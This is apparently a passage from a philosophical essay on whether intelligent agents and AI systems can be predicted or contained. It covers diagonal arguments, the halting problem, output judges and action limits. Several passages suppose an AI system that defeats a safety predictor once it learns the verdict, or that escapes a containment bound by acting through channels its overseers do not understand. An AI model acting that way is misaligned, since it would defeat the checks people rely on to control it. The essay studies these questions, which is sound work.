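The proof also assumes that the agent can choose any of the options, knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything this information implies before he has to choose. Suppose the information implies that he will choose option *m*, and suppose he really will. He works this out, realises that the predictor expects *m*, and chooses something else, which contradicts the supposition. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none, and if all of it is correct, it implies none. More information doesn't help the predictor if the agent has it too. Scriven compares this to Gödel's theorem, according to which certain mathematical systems always contain an unprovable formula, however much one strengthens them.

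One could object that the proof begs the question, because if we really knew everything about a person, he would have to do what we predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment on himself. In each of ten rounds, a predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns it the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so the chance that none of the ten matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that a person can go against a prediction after hearing it. But when nobody announces a prediction, the proof requires that he be able to work out the all-knowing psychologist's prediction for himself, and the experiment gives no evidence of that ability.

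Scriven also answers the suggestion that a third person could watch both parties, see what the predictor expects and predict the opposite. This works unless the agent is also contrary towards the third person and knows what that person knows. However, an agent with *n* options can falsify at most *n* − 1 different predictions at once, because if *n* observers each name a different option, one of them must be right.

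### The problem of time

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), found a hidden premise in Scriven's proof. They call the two parties the predictor and the avoider. If the predictor fails because his computer is too slow, we learn nothing about the avoider, so the failure is interesting only if the predictor has enough calculation available to finish. The avoider must also have enough to finish, or he can't reproduce the prediction and act against it. Scriven assumes that both can have enough at once, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

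It is doubtful that both the predictor and the avoider can finish their calculations, because each has to calculate what the other is calculating. Suppose, for simplicity, that each has to run through all the steps available to the other and then take one more. If the predictor has 1,000 steps and the avoider has 900, the predictor finishes but the avoider doesn't, so the avoider never learns the prediction and it comes true. If the avoider has 1,100 steps instead, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other, which is impossible. Real calculations might not follow this rule, but Lewis and Richardson see no reason to expect that any pair of amounts would let both parties finish.

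Lewis and Richardson think an ambiguity hides the problem. For any avoider, some possible predictor can do enough calculation to finish, and for any predictor, some possible avoider can. These claims are easily mistaken for the claim that both can finish against each other. They accept Scriven's argument as a proof that every predictor has some avoider it can't predict. But Scriven wants to prove that there is a single avoider that no predictor can predict, and for that he needs the Compatibility Premise.

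A predictor who knows that the avoider will do the opposite of what he predicts can't succeed by reversing his prediction, either. However many times he reverses it, he has to settle on a final prediction, and an avoider who can calculate enough will work out that prediction and do the opposite.

Scriven could reply by imagining an avoider with no limits, who delays his choice until he has reproduced the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson object that if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither stops calculating until it has finished. If one finishes, the other eventually can too, and the Compatibility Premise is true. The premise is false only if both calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

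Their reply also shows how to reconcile Scriven's proof with determinism. In a deterministic world, complete information implies what the agent will do, whether or not anybody works it out. According to Scriven's proof, the predictor's information can't imply this if the agent can derive all its consequences in time. So the proof also limits what the agent can calculate, since a contrary agent who has complete information in such a world can't derive all its consequences in time.

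*Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post, raises a related objection to a similar proof, in which a device predicts what someone will do and the person does something else. The proof assumes that the device predicts quickly. If it needs more than a day to predict one day ahead, its prediction always comes too late for the person to defy. The post grants that such a slow device would be useless anyway.

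Lewis and Richardson's objection succeeds against the claim that some agents are unpredictable to everybody. It is much less reassuring when the predictor can do less calculation than the agent, because then the agent may well be the one that finishes calculating. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require a safety predictor to be simpler than the system, so if "simpler" means that it takes less calculation, the predictor starts at a disadvantage. To defeat the prediction, however, the system must also know what information the predictor uses and want to prove it wrong.

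### Predictors inside and outside the world

It doesn't matter who calculates faster if the predictor has to announce its prediction. Ismael considers a box with a red light and a green light. If someone enters the prediction "green", it flashes red, and if someone enters "red", it flashes green. Even a predictor with unlimited time, information and computing power can't enter a correct prediction, because the box flashes the other color after receiving it.

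Ismael asks how this is possible if the world is deterministic, since an intelligence like Laplace's ought to be able to calculate which light will flash. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers (2010) with emphasising that the predictor's position matters. A prediction made by someone inside the world is a physical event, such as ink on paper or current in a wire, and it can act on the box, unlike a prediction made by an observer outside the world.

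Let 1 stand for green and 0 for red, and let *p* be the prediction that goes into the box and *a* the light that flashes. The box makes *a* = 1 − *p*. The predictor is right only if *p* = *a*, which would require *p* = ½, and the box has no such light. The outside observer's prediction, *q*, never enters the box. He can work out *p* from the past and *a* from *p*, so he can always set *q* equal to *a*. If the predictor inside is going to enter "green", the observer foresees a red flash.

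Dorst agrees with this but doesn't think it solves the paradox, because it doesn't explain what prevents a predictor inside the world from having all the facts and laws and calculating correctly. Ismael answers that such a predictor can never know that its list of facts is complete. Dorst objects that the predictor doesn't need to know this, since a lucky guess would do just as well. If the predictor gets tired of collecting facts and correctly guesses that it has them all, its calculation should give the correct light, yet the box will falsify it. Dorst also imagines a small world consisting of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges and very simple laws. An inhabitant could explore the whole grid, and it is hard to see why it couldn't learn the complete state.

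Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael put forward in 2016 and later gave up. On this view, laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and don't make anything happen. Dorst compares them to a melody, which depends on all its notes and doesn't produce them. The flash of the box is one of the events that the laws summarise. If someone calculates a prediction correctly from the complete facts and the box falsifies it, then the summary used in the calculation wasn't the true one. Dorst thinks this explains why the prediction had to be wrong. However, the solution works only if there are not yet any facts about the future, and Dorst admits that philosophers don't usually combine that claim with this view of laws. Others, including Garrett and Joaquin (2021), hold that nothing needs explaining, since a correct prediction that the box then falsifies is a contradiction.

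Rummens reports that Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to the theory of computation. Gijsbers constructs a case in which the agent's action is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine it, and claims that undecidability underlies every case of the paradox. Rummens accepts the example as technically correct but rejects the general claim. A predictor that can't find an answer that will come true might pick one at random or refuse to answer. Someone who knows how it works can say exactly what it will do and how the agent will respond. Rummens also thinks the example is too artificial for us to learn much from it about how people deal with one another. He seems to be right about the box with two lights, since it is easy to list what it does with each input. Undecidability is more likely to matter when the agent and the predictor each have to calculate what the other will do.

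*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable. The dispute is about what determinism means and why the prediction fails. None of Ismael, Dorst and Rummens doubts that a prediction fails when it is revealed to a working counterpredictive device. For someone who has to tell an agent what they predict it will do, that failure matters more than the explanation for it.

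### What intelligence adds

The case of the box does not depend on thought. An engineer could wire a beeper to stay silent when it receives the signal "you will beep" and to beep when it receives "you will not beep". The beeper would cost a few euros, and even the best predictor could not send it a correct prediction. In *The Open Universe*, Ismael describes a bet on a switch of this kind, in which you pay one dollar and win 10,000 dollars if you correctly predict whether the switch will go up or down, but you have to reveal your prediction to the switch. Anyone who understood the wiring would refuse the bet, because the switch always does the opposite of what you predict.

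A predictor can even defeat its own prediction. In another of Ismael's examples, programmers build a computer to answer every factual question and ask it whether the answer about to appear on its screen is "no". Whichever answer it displays is wrong, because displaying "no" makes the true answer "yes", and displaying "yes" makes it "no". Any other computer could answer correctly, and so could this one at another time. Ismael says that people who try to program an artificial general intelligence run into such problems because their system's own actions are part of what happens in the world.

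So an agent doesn't need intelligence to defeat a prediction that reaches it, and intelligence alone doesn't ensure that it will. A brilliant agent that doesn't mind being predicted may read the forecast, agree with it and do what it predicted anyway. The argument is therefore a poor basis for any special claim about intelligent agents. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, a chapter of her 2016 book, Ismael suggests that our ability to act against any announced prediction is a concrete, practical sense in which our actions are free. But the beeper can also act against any prediction announced to it, and nobody would call it free. The difference, if there is one, is that people can choose whether to be contrary, depending on who is predicting them and why, and the beeper can't.

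An agent that deliberates may discover the prediction without being told. The engineer can predict the beeper if he cuts the wire to it, but the buyer may not keep his forecast from Ruth by sealing it in an envelope. She may notice that he has sent a surveyor to measure the building and infer that he expects her to sell. She could also reconstruct the forecast. If he based it on twelve years of quotes, contracts and refusals, she has copies of them all and can work out what they suggest about her. A behavioural predictor is especially vulnerable to this, because the agent was present at everything in the record.

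This ability has limits that the beeper with its wire intact doesn't have. Ruth has to be right about what the buyer knows, and she can go wrong by overestimating it. Suppose she assumes he has heard about her bad back and therefore expects her to sell, so she refuses out of spite. If he in fact knows nothing about her back and predicted from her record that she would refuse, his prediction comes true. Scriven notes this danger, and he also advises a predictor with secret information to save it for an occasion when a great deal is at stake. Once the predictor acts on it, the agent can learn that it exists. Rummens says more generally that secret knowledge is useful to the predictor only if he acts on it, and that acting on it may give it away.

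A coarse prediction may be safer, but only if the agent can't or won't falsify it. Scriven grants that we can always predict that an agent will choose one of its options. If there are ten options and we have no idea which it prefers, we can also be fairly confident that it won't choose the tenth. A contrary agent that is told this can choose the tenth, but it can't falsify the prediction that it will choose one of the ten. Similarly, a prisoner who hates his guards can falsify "you will stay on your bunk" but not "you will stay in your cell", as long as the lock holds.

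The same is true of a safety predictor. If the agent has no way to leave the target set, learning the verdict doesn't let it make the verdict false. If it can leave, much depends on how people use the verdict. Suppose an AI system would leave the target set as soon as it learned that the predictor had declared it safe, and its developer never switches on a system without such a declaration. The predictor can't correctly declare this system safe if the system will learn of the declaration. But if the predictor doesn't declare it safe, the system stays off and does no harm. The diagonal argument rules out a predictor that gives a correct verdict on every system that learns its verdict, but not one that never calls a dangerous system safe. A predictor that called nothing safe would also meet that standard.

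## The view that no general predictor of programs exists

A computer program can make a prediction about itself false without receiving the prediction as input, because its code can run a copy of the predictor and then do the opposite. In 1936 Alan Turing used this to prove that no single procedure can predict every program. Several researchers have argued from his proof that nobody could reliably predict or control a sufficiently intelligent AI system, although the proof itself does not concern intelligence or deliberation.

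### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 never does. For other programs, it is harder to tell. According to Goldbach's conjecture, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A short program could test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt if it finds an exception. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would know whether the conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742. Running the program would settle the question only if it halts, because however long it has been running, it might still halt later.

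A solution to the halting problem would be a procedure that determines, without error and in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose there were one, and call it H. We could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if H answers yes and halts if H answers no. When we run Contrary on its own text, it therefore loops if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will loop. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This is the diagonal argument again, except that Contrary computes the prediction for itself, as Scriven advised contrary agents to do.

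Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no procedure correctly answers every instance of it in finite time. The halting problem is undecidable even though we can easily tell that many programs halt, such as one that counts to 10.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that almost every general question about what programs do is undecidable too. Rice's theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any given program ever prints the word "sell". To find out whether some program halts, we could write a new one that silently runs it and then prints "sell". The new program prints the word only if the old one halts, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, and therefore it can't exist. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such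 as whether it has more than 100 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect controller for AI systems, which stops a program if running it would harm humans and otherwise lets it run. The controller needs a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that returns "true" if running the program *R* on the input *D* harms humans and "false" if it doesn't. They assume a precise definition of "harm". Their proof that no such procedure exists goes as follows.

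1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.
3. *T* runs in isolation and can't harm anyone by itself. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. If Harm existed, we could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* halts on *I*.
5. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm doesn't exist.

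For example, someone could connect the Goldbach program to a floodgate above a town, so that the gate opens if the program finds an exception. Anyone who wanted to know for certain whether the town was in danger would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture.

HaltHarm is only two lines long and isn't intelligent. To extend the argument to a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the agent's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, a program that can run any other program. They also assume that the agent can receive any input that a universal machine can, and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem of containing a superintelligence.

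The assumption is plausible but too weak to support the conclusion. It covers only what the agent *can* do, whereas the proof requires an agent that *will* run *T* to the end and then do harm because *T* halted. Suppose a computer with no connection to the floodgate runs any program a customer sends and prints the result. It is as universal as a computer can be, and nobody can always predict whether it will finish a customer's job, but we can be certain that it won't open the gate.

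The controller that Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind must also let every harmless program run, which is a demanding standard. Like the diagonal argument about disclosed verdicts, the theorem doesn't rule out a more cautious controller that stops every program nobody has proved harmless. They say that approximate methods could at best leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. They also concede that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and are confident for practical purposes that no disaster will follow. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but say that computability theory can't settle the question.

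### All programs or one program

Sevilla and Burden replied on behalf of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They argue that developers need to judge only the program they are building, not arbitrary programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

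One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols before it halts, among those with a given number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers in general. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled. They seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases, which shows that people can answer particular instances of an undecidable question. But these machines are tiny, and the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the record holder, so the example offers little reassurance to someone who has only weeks to check a large AI system.

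Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs, so they assumed that a superintelligence could run any program. CSER answers that developers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose programs likely to finish and to help. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle. The restriction would be more limiting today than it seemed in 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs. But an agent can give each program a time limit, which is much less restrictive than not running programs.

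*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, still makes the inference that CSER rejects. It appeals to the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any AI system powerful enough for AGI will behave unpredictably. Yet engineers routinely write predictable programs in languages that can express every possible computation. CSER does accept that a complex program may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

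Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's remark about reliable calculators makes the same point as CSER's reply, but they still put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. Engineers' ability to verify a calculator is no evidence that anyone can verify an AGI. This seems right, but it doesn't depend on Turing's theorem. Kuhn's shorter post, which relies on the theorem, therefore gets less support from it than he suggests.

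### Where Rice's theorem does not apply

Rice's theorem concerns only a program's inputs and outputs. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that much of what we want from an intelligent machine also depends on how it arrives at its outputs. He calls a trait "semantic" if any two machines that give the same outputs for the same inputs either both have it or both lack it. All other traits are "syntactic", and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them.

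In one of his examples, a self-driving bus carrying twenty children has less than a second to avoid going over a cliff. Two programs might choose the same manoeuvre, one in half a second and the other in a minute, but only the first would save the children. In another, a machine writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then does exactly what an ordinary machine would do. Its outputs never reveal the secret, but someone who watched its memory could read it. If "moral" and "contained" depend on details like running time and memory contents, Rice's theorem can't show that these traits are undecidable.

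But this doesn't make them decidable. Consider the trait "has an even number of lines and halts on every input". It is syntactic, because adding a blank line can remove it without changing any output, but it is also undecidable. If a program has an odd number of lines, we can add a blank one, so a procedure that detected this trait would let us decide whether any program halts on every input, which is impossible. Fox leaves open whether the traits we care about are decidable, and suspects that containment isn't. He also agrees that "never gives a harmful output" is undecidable if harm depends on outputs alone. His criticism is stronger against another claim by Alfonseca and colleagues, that Rice's theorem prevents us from deciding whether a machine is intelligent. Fox thinks that intelligence depends partly on speed, and remarks that people would have been less impressed by ChatGPT if it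 had taken a year to reply.

Speed also matters for the proof about harm, which depends on a program that may run forever before it does anything. But we can determine whether a program will do harm within its first million steps on a given input by simulating those steps.

### Systems that someone can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose that developers build AI systems that always halt. An ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so a verifier could run the network on every one and pass each output to a "judge", a program that approves or rejects it. This makes it decidable whether the network ever gives a bad output, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the check is impractical.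 A 300-bit input, about 38 letters of text, already has about 2 × 10^90 possible values.

Their less demanding method is to run the judge while the system is in use and replace every output it rejects with a harmless default. The last step of the lorry-loading program does the same when it rejects any plan over 18 tonnes. If the judge is correct and the network can affect the world only through outputs the judge has approved, nobody has to predict what the network will propose, however intelligent it is. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is writing the judge.

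The guarantee is easy to lose. Melo and colleagues explain in their preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that a language model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever even though each call halts, and a judge that sees only single outputs may miss their combined effect. The researchers suggest a counter for the whole run, which forces the agent into one of a small number of final states. They would like only about 32 such states, so that human specialists could examine each one. They accept that a deadline makes the agent less capable.

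The title of Melo and colleagues' paper claims too much, because halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable. For any program *T*, we can write a second program that takes a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and does harm if *T* has halted by then. The second program always halts, but it is harmless on every input only if *T* never halts. A procedure that could determine whether any given program of this kind is harmless would solve the halting problem. The neural network avoids this difficulty because the size of its input is also limited. Melo and colleagues also acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

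Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee for one fixed system is of little use if the system can rewrite itself. He accepts that a single finite system is checkable in principle, though the check may take an impractical amount of computation. But he applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next rewrite will preserve a safety property. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

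The proof applies only to rewriting procedures that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and not every procedure does. Suppose the lorry program improves its planning routine every night but cannot alter the weight check. Its plans keep changing, but none ever exceeds 18 tonnes. A more flexible system could require each rewrite to come with a proof that the safety property still holds. Checking a finished proof is mechanical, although no procedure can find a proof for every safe rewrite. Gumbau Mezquita regards such methods, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code, as sacrifices. He is right that they give something up, because the system would have to reject safe rewrites that nobody has proved safe. It is unclear how much generality the system would lose in practice, and his theorem doesn't measure this.

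All these methods also need a rule that a program can check. "Keep the logs for 24 months" is such a rule, but "the disclosure must be adequate" isn't. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell the two kinds apart. Four models sorted 832 conditions, including some from the EU's AI Act and from the guidance of FINRA, a US financial regulator. They agreed almost perfectly on the obvious cases but often disagreed about regulatory text. Of 231 regulatory conditions, GPT-4o classed 41 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classed 145. The order reversed on 73 rules for a working AI agent, where GPT-4o classed 62 as checkable and Llama 3.1 classed 48. These models are old, but a newer reasoning model did worse, wrongly classing 92 per cent of the agent rules that call for judgement as checkable. The error rates are uncertain because a language model supplied most of the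 answer key, but the disagreement between the models doesn't depend on that key.

Rhodes uses "decidable" only by analogy with Turing's sense. Nobody has written down exactly what "adequate" or "harms humans" requires. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming a precise definition. For someone checking an actual system, the lack of one may well be a bigger obstacle than the halting problem.

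### One predictor for all agents, or one for each

Turing proved that no single predictor is right about every program, but each program may still have its own predictor that is right about it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's self-prediction argument is meant to show that no sufficiently intelligent agent has a simple and certain predictor, even one that works only for that agent. Their conclusion would not follow from Turing's theorem even if every intelligent agent were a program.

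The theorem can't rule out a predictor for one agent in one situation. The agent will either do harm or not, so either a program that just prints "harm" or one that just prints "no harm" is correct. Someone who doesn't know which program is correct still needs a reason to trust one of them, but the theorem doesn't imply that nobody can find such a reason.

The theorem can rule out a predictor that covers a single agent in *every* situation, but only for certain agents. For example, no procedure correctly predicts the single program HaltHarm for every *T* and *I*. The same is true of any agent that runs whatever program it receives and does harm if the program halts. An agent doesn't need intelligence to behave like this, and an intelligent agent may never do so.

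The buyer wants to predict one woman's answer to one offer, so Turing's theorem gives him no reason to think his program must fail. The self-prediction argument would give him such a reason if it were sound, but it rests on an intuition about deliberation rather than on a proof.

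## The view that intelligent agents can be predicted from their goals and limits

Suppose Ruth's two employees know that she would do almost anything to keep them in work. They can't foresee what she will tell the buyer on Friday. She might refuse, make him promise in writing to keep the shop open, or look for another buyer. But they can be fairly confident that they will have jobs in January, because protecting their jobs will be part of her reason for whatever she does. People who think intelligent agents are predictable mostly reason like this, from what the agent wants and is able to do, without trying to follow its deliberation.

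### Foreseeing the result but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, gives the best-known example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines watching the world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is much weaker than both, so he can only guess the best move in each position, and he would make the same guess whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore doesn't change the moves he expects, but it does change how he expects the game to end. He can't say which final position will occur, but he gives most of his probability to the enormous number of positions in which Kasparov has won. A draw or a win for Mr G would count against his belief.

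Yudkowsky's prediction starts from the agent's goal, whereas astronomers predict the planets by calculating forwards from their present positions. A passenger being driven to the airport by a friend in a strange city can't say which way the friend will turn at the next junction, but can be confident that they will reach the airport. The passenger would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and had to make completely different turns. The passenger only needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

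Yudkowsky later called this state of knowledge "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. According to the entry *Vingean uncertainty* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, as a program becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions but more confident about their final outcome. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play equally well by making those moves.

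The entry includes a thought experiment that separates predicting a player's moves from predicting who will win. Suppose that at every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If it has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your move forecasts for the two programs are now identical, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecasts of Deep Blue's moves therefore don't include your knowledge that it is good at winning. This is possible only because you can't calculate where every sequence of moves would lead.

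One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that nobody can easily calculate a pinball's path through the bumpers, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole, and gravity isn't intelligent. Another replied that the probability of each bounce is enough to show that the ball will come down, but the probability of each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to show that he will win. A third pointed out that thermostats raise the same supposed puzzle. If he sets one to 20 degrees, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat comparison seems right, because any system that reliably corrects departures from a target allows this kind of prediction. A more intelligent system can correct for a wider range of obstacles.

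Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect a general trade-off between intelligence and predictability. They say that if a less intelligent system can easily predict what another system will do, the second system is arguably not so intelligent. The Kasparov example suggests that this trade-off applies to moves but not to results, since it is safer to bet on a player winning the stronger that player is.

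Knowing an agent's goal helps predict only outcomes that bear on that goal. Knowing that Kasparov wants to win, for example, helps little in predicting whether he will still have both bishops at the end of the game. The strength of the opposition matters too. A forecast based on Kasparov's goal and his record against human players would have been wrong about his 1997 match against the computer Deep Blue, which he lost.

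### Treating a system as rational

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the "physical stance", one traces the electrical currents through its circuits. From the "design stance", one follows its program and assumes that it works as designed, much as people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Dennett thought the best chess computers were already too complex for either method to be practical. That leaves the "intentional stance", in which one treats the computer as a rational agent, ascribes goals and information to it, and works out which move would be most reasonable.

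Dennett developed the idea in *True Believers* (1981). The predictor first works out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and then what it ought to want. As a working rule, the predictor can assume that the agent has learned every truth relevant to its interests and available from its experience. In chess, this usually narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with some merit. In other cases, it gives a good but coarse prediction. For example, the predictor can't foresee every purchase a stock trader will make, but may be very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today.

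The method also takes very little calculation. Dennett imagines a Martian who can predict people only by calculating the motion of every particle, and who competes against an Earthling. Both watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car with two people and a bottle in it will arrive within the hour. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. Without the idea that people have beliefs and desires, the Martian could not explain the Earthling's success.

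This method assumes that deliberation has already succeeded. Dennett starts from the ideal that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and then lowers the standard as the circumstances require. Someone who applied the ideal to Ruth on Monday would assume that she had already concluded from the evidence about her landlord that her lease was ending, and would expect her to accept an offer for the big press that afternoon. Ruth doesn't reach that conclusion until Tuesday evening, so the prediction would probably be right on Wednesday but wrong on Monday. The method works best when one conclusion is clearly the most reasonable and the agent has had time to reach it. When the reasons are closely balanced, it gives no clear answer.

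Dennett called such predictions "very precarious". They depend on guesses about what the system knows and wants, they may require judging which action is best without a clear standard, and they can't account for the system's lapses or design flaws. Chance events can also make them wrong, for example if Mrs Gardner's husband has a puncture. The predictors that Dennett and Yudkowsky describe are simple but not certain, so they don't refute Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. They do show how much one can foresee about a thinking agent with very little effort.

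### What a fixed limit guarantees

A better candidate for a counterexample is a chess program that provably never makes an illegal move. Suppose the program lists every legal move, scores each by searching many moves ahead, and plays the one with the highest score. Because it chooses only from this list, its move is legal in every position where the game isn't over. The proof doesn't depend on the scoring, so it is equally short whether the scoring takes a second or a year. Its conclusion is certain as long as the computer works properly, but it doesn't show which move the program will make in any given position.

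The chess program, like the lorry-loading program with its weight limit, could check this proof itself and would still have to search for its move. The Arbital entry *Vinge's Principle* describes a similar situation, in which an agent designs its own successor. The agent has to decide whether to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact outputs, so it can rely only on general claims about all of them. For example, a chess program that rewrote its scoring routine could confirm that the new version would always play legally without knowing which moves it would choose.

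The example refutes the claim that an intelligent system can't be certain of anything about its conclusions in advance. But nothing the chess program works out can make an illegal move more likely. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could therefore accept the example and still deny that the same method can guarantee that a system will do no harm.

Harmful moves are harder to exclude than illegal ones because harm depends on a move's consequences. Checking that a move is legal requires only the rules and the game so far. Checking that it doesn't lose the queen on the next turn also requires looking at about 30 possible replies, and checking that it can't lead to a lost game may require considering every continuation. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 10^118 ways to play 80 turns. Even so, chess is an easy case, because everything that matters happens on the board and follows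 known rules.

The AI system that pays a company's bills has no such advantage. The rule "No payment over 10,000 euros" is like legality, because a program can check it by looking at the payment. A program can't check "No payment goes to a thief" that way, because the same payment may be harmless or harmful depending on who controls the account. A developer can guarantee that the system will obey the first rule however cleverly it reasons, but guaranteeing the second also requires facts about the world that the developer may not have.

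Sometimes a limit on a system's actions rules out a whole class of consequences. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The program can't do that because it has no arm. This kind of prediction can be as certain as our knowledge of how the system is connected to the world, and it doesn't become less certain as the program gets better at chess.

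This view becomes weaker if the program can affect people or things that the observer doesn't fully understand. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, noughts and crosses is simple enough to explore completely, unless the real task is to beat a human opponent, whom the player might bribe or distract. The entry adds that in domains whose rules we don't fully know, we might not recognise an AI system's solution even if someone described it to us, just as a person in the 11th century would not understand a drawing of a modern air conditioner. A proof that a system's limited actions can't cause harm therefore depends on a complete list of what those actions can do. Someone could draw up this list for a program that only prints chess moves, but it is hard to see how anyone could complete it for a system that can write to people and run code.

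### How an observer could know the goal

We know that Kasparov is trying to win at chess, because the rules define winning and a world champion has good reason to want to win. But an observer of an unfamiliar AI system has to find out its goal. A system's utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system prefers it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that appealing to this function avoids the prediction problem. They consider three accounts of what the function is and find a different fault with each.

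Predicting a system's behaviour from its utility function is circular if the function only summarises what the system tends to do. On this account, saying that rabbits desire carrots means only that they tend to eat them. To know that a system doesn't want to hurt people, one would already have to know that it tends not to. If the system acquires its utility function in training, nobody can be sure what it has learned. If developers build the function in by hand, they know what it is, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider building it this way a "technological fantasy" for the kinds of systems likely to lead to AGI.

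The charge of circularity holds only if the summary includes the behaviour one is trying to predict. A summary of Kasparov's past games doesn't include tomorrow's, so using it to predict that he will win tomorrow isn't circular. A goal can also support predictions that a list of past actions doesn't. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, considers an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses. He doubts that physiology would reveal anything common to these actions but absent from the animal's other behaviour. Seeing them all as attempts to get food lets us make predictions we otherwise couldn't, perhaps including that the animal will learn to open an unfamiliar container.

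The bill-paying system shows why this extra content is both useful and risky. Its 10,000 approved payments fit the goal "pay only what the manager approves", but they also fit "pay whoever is really owed the money". The two goals lead to different actions once the system discovers that the manager is stealing. An observer who knew the system's goal could predict what it would do in that case, but the payment record doesn't show which goal the system has.

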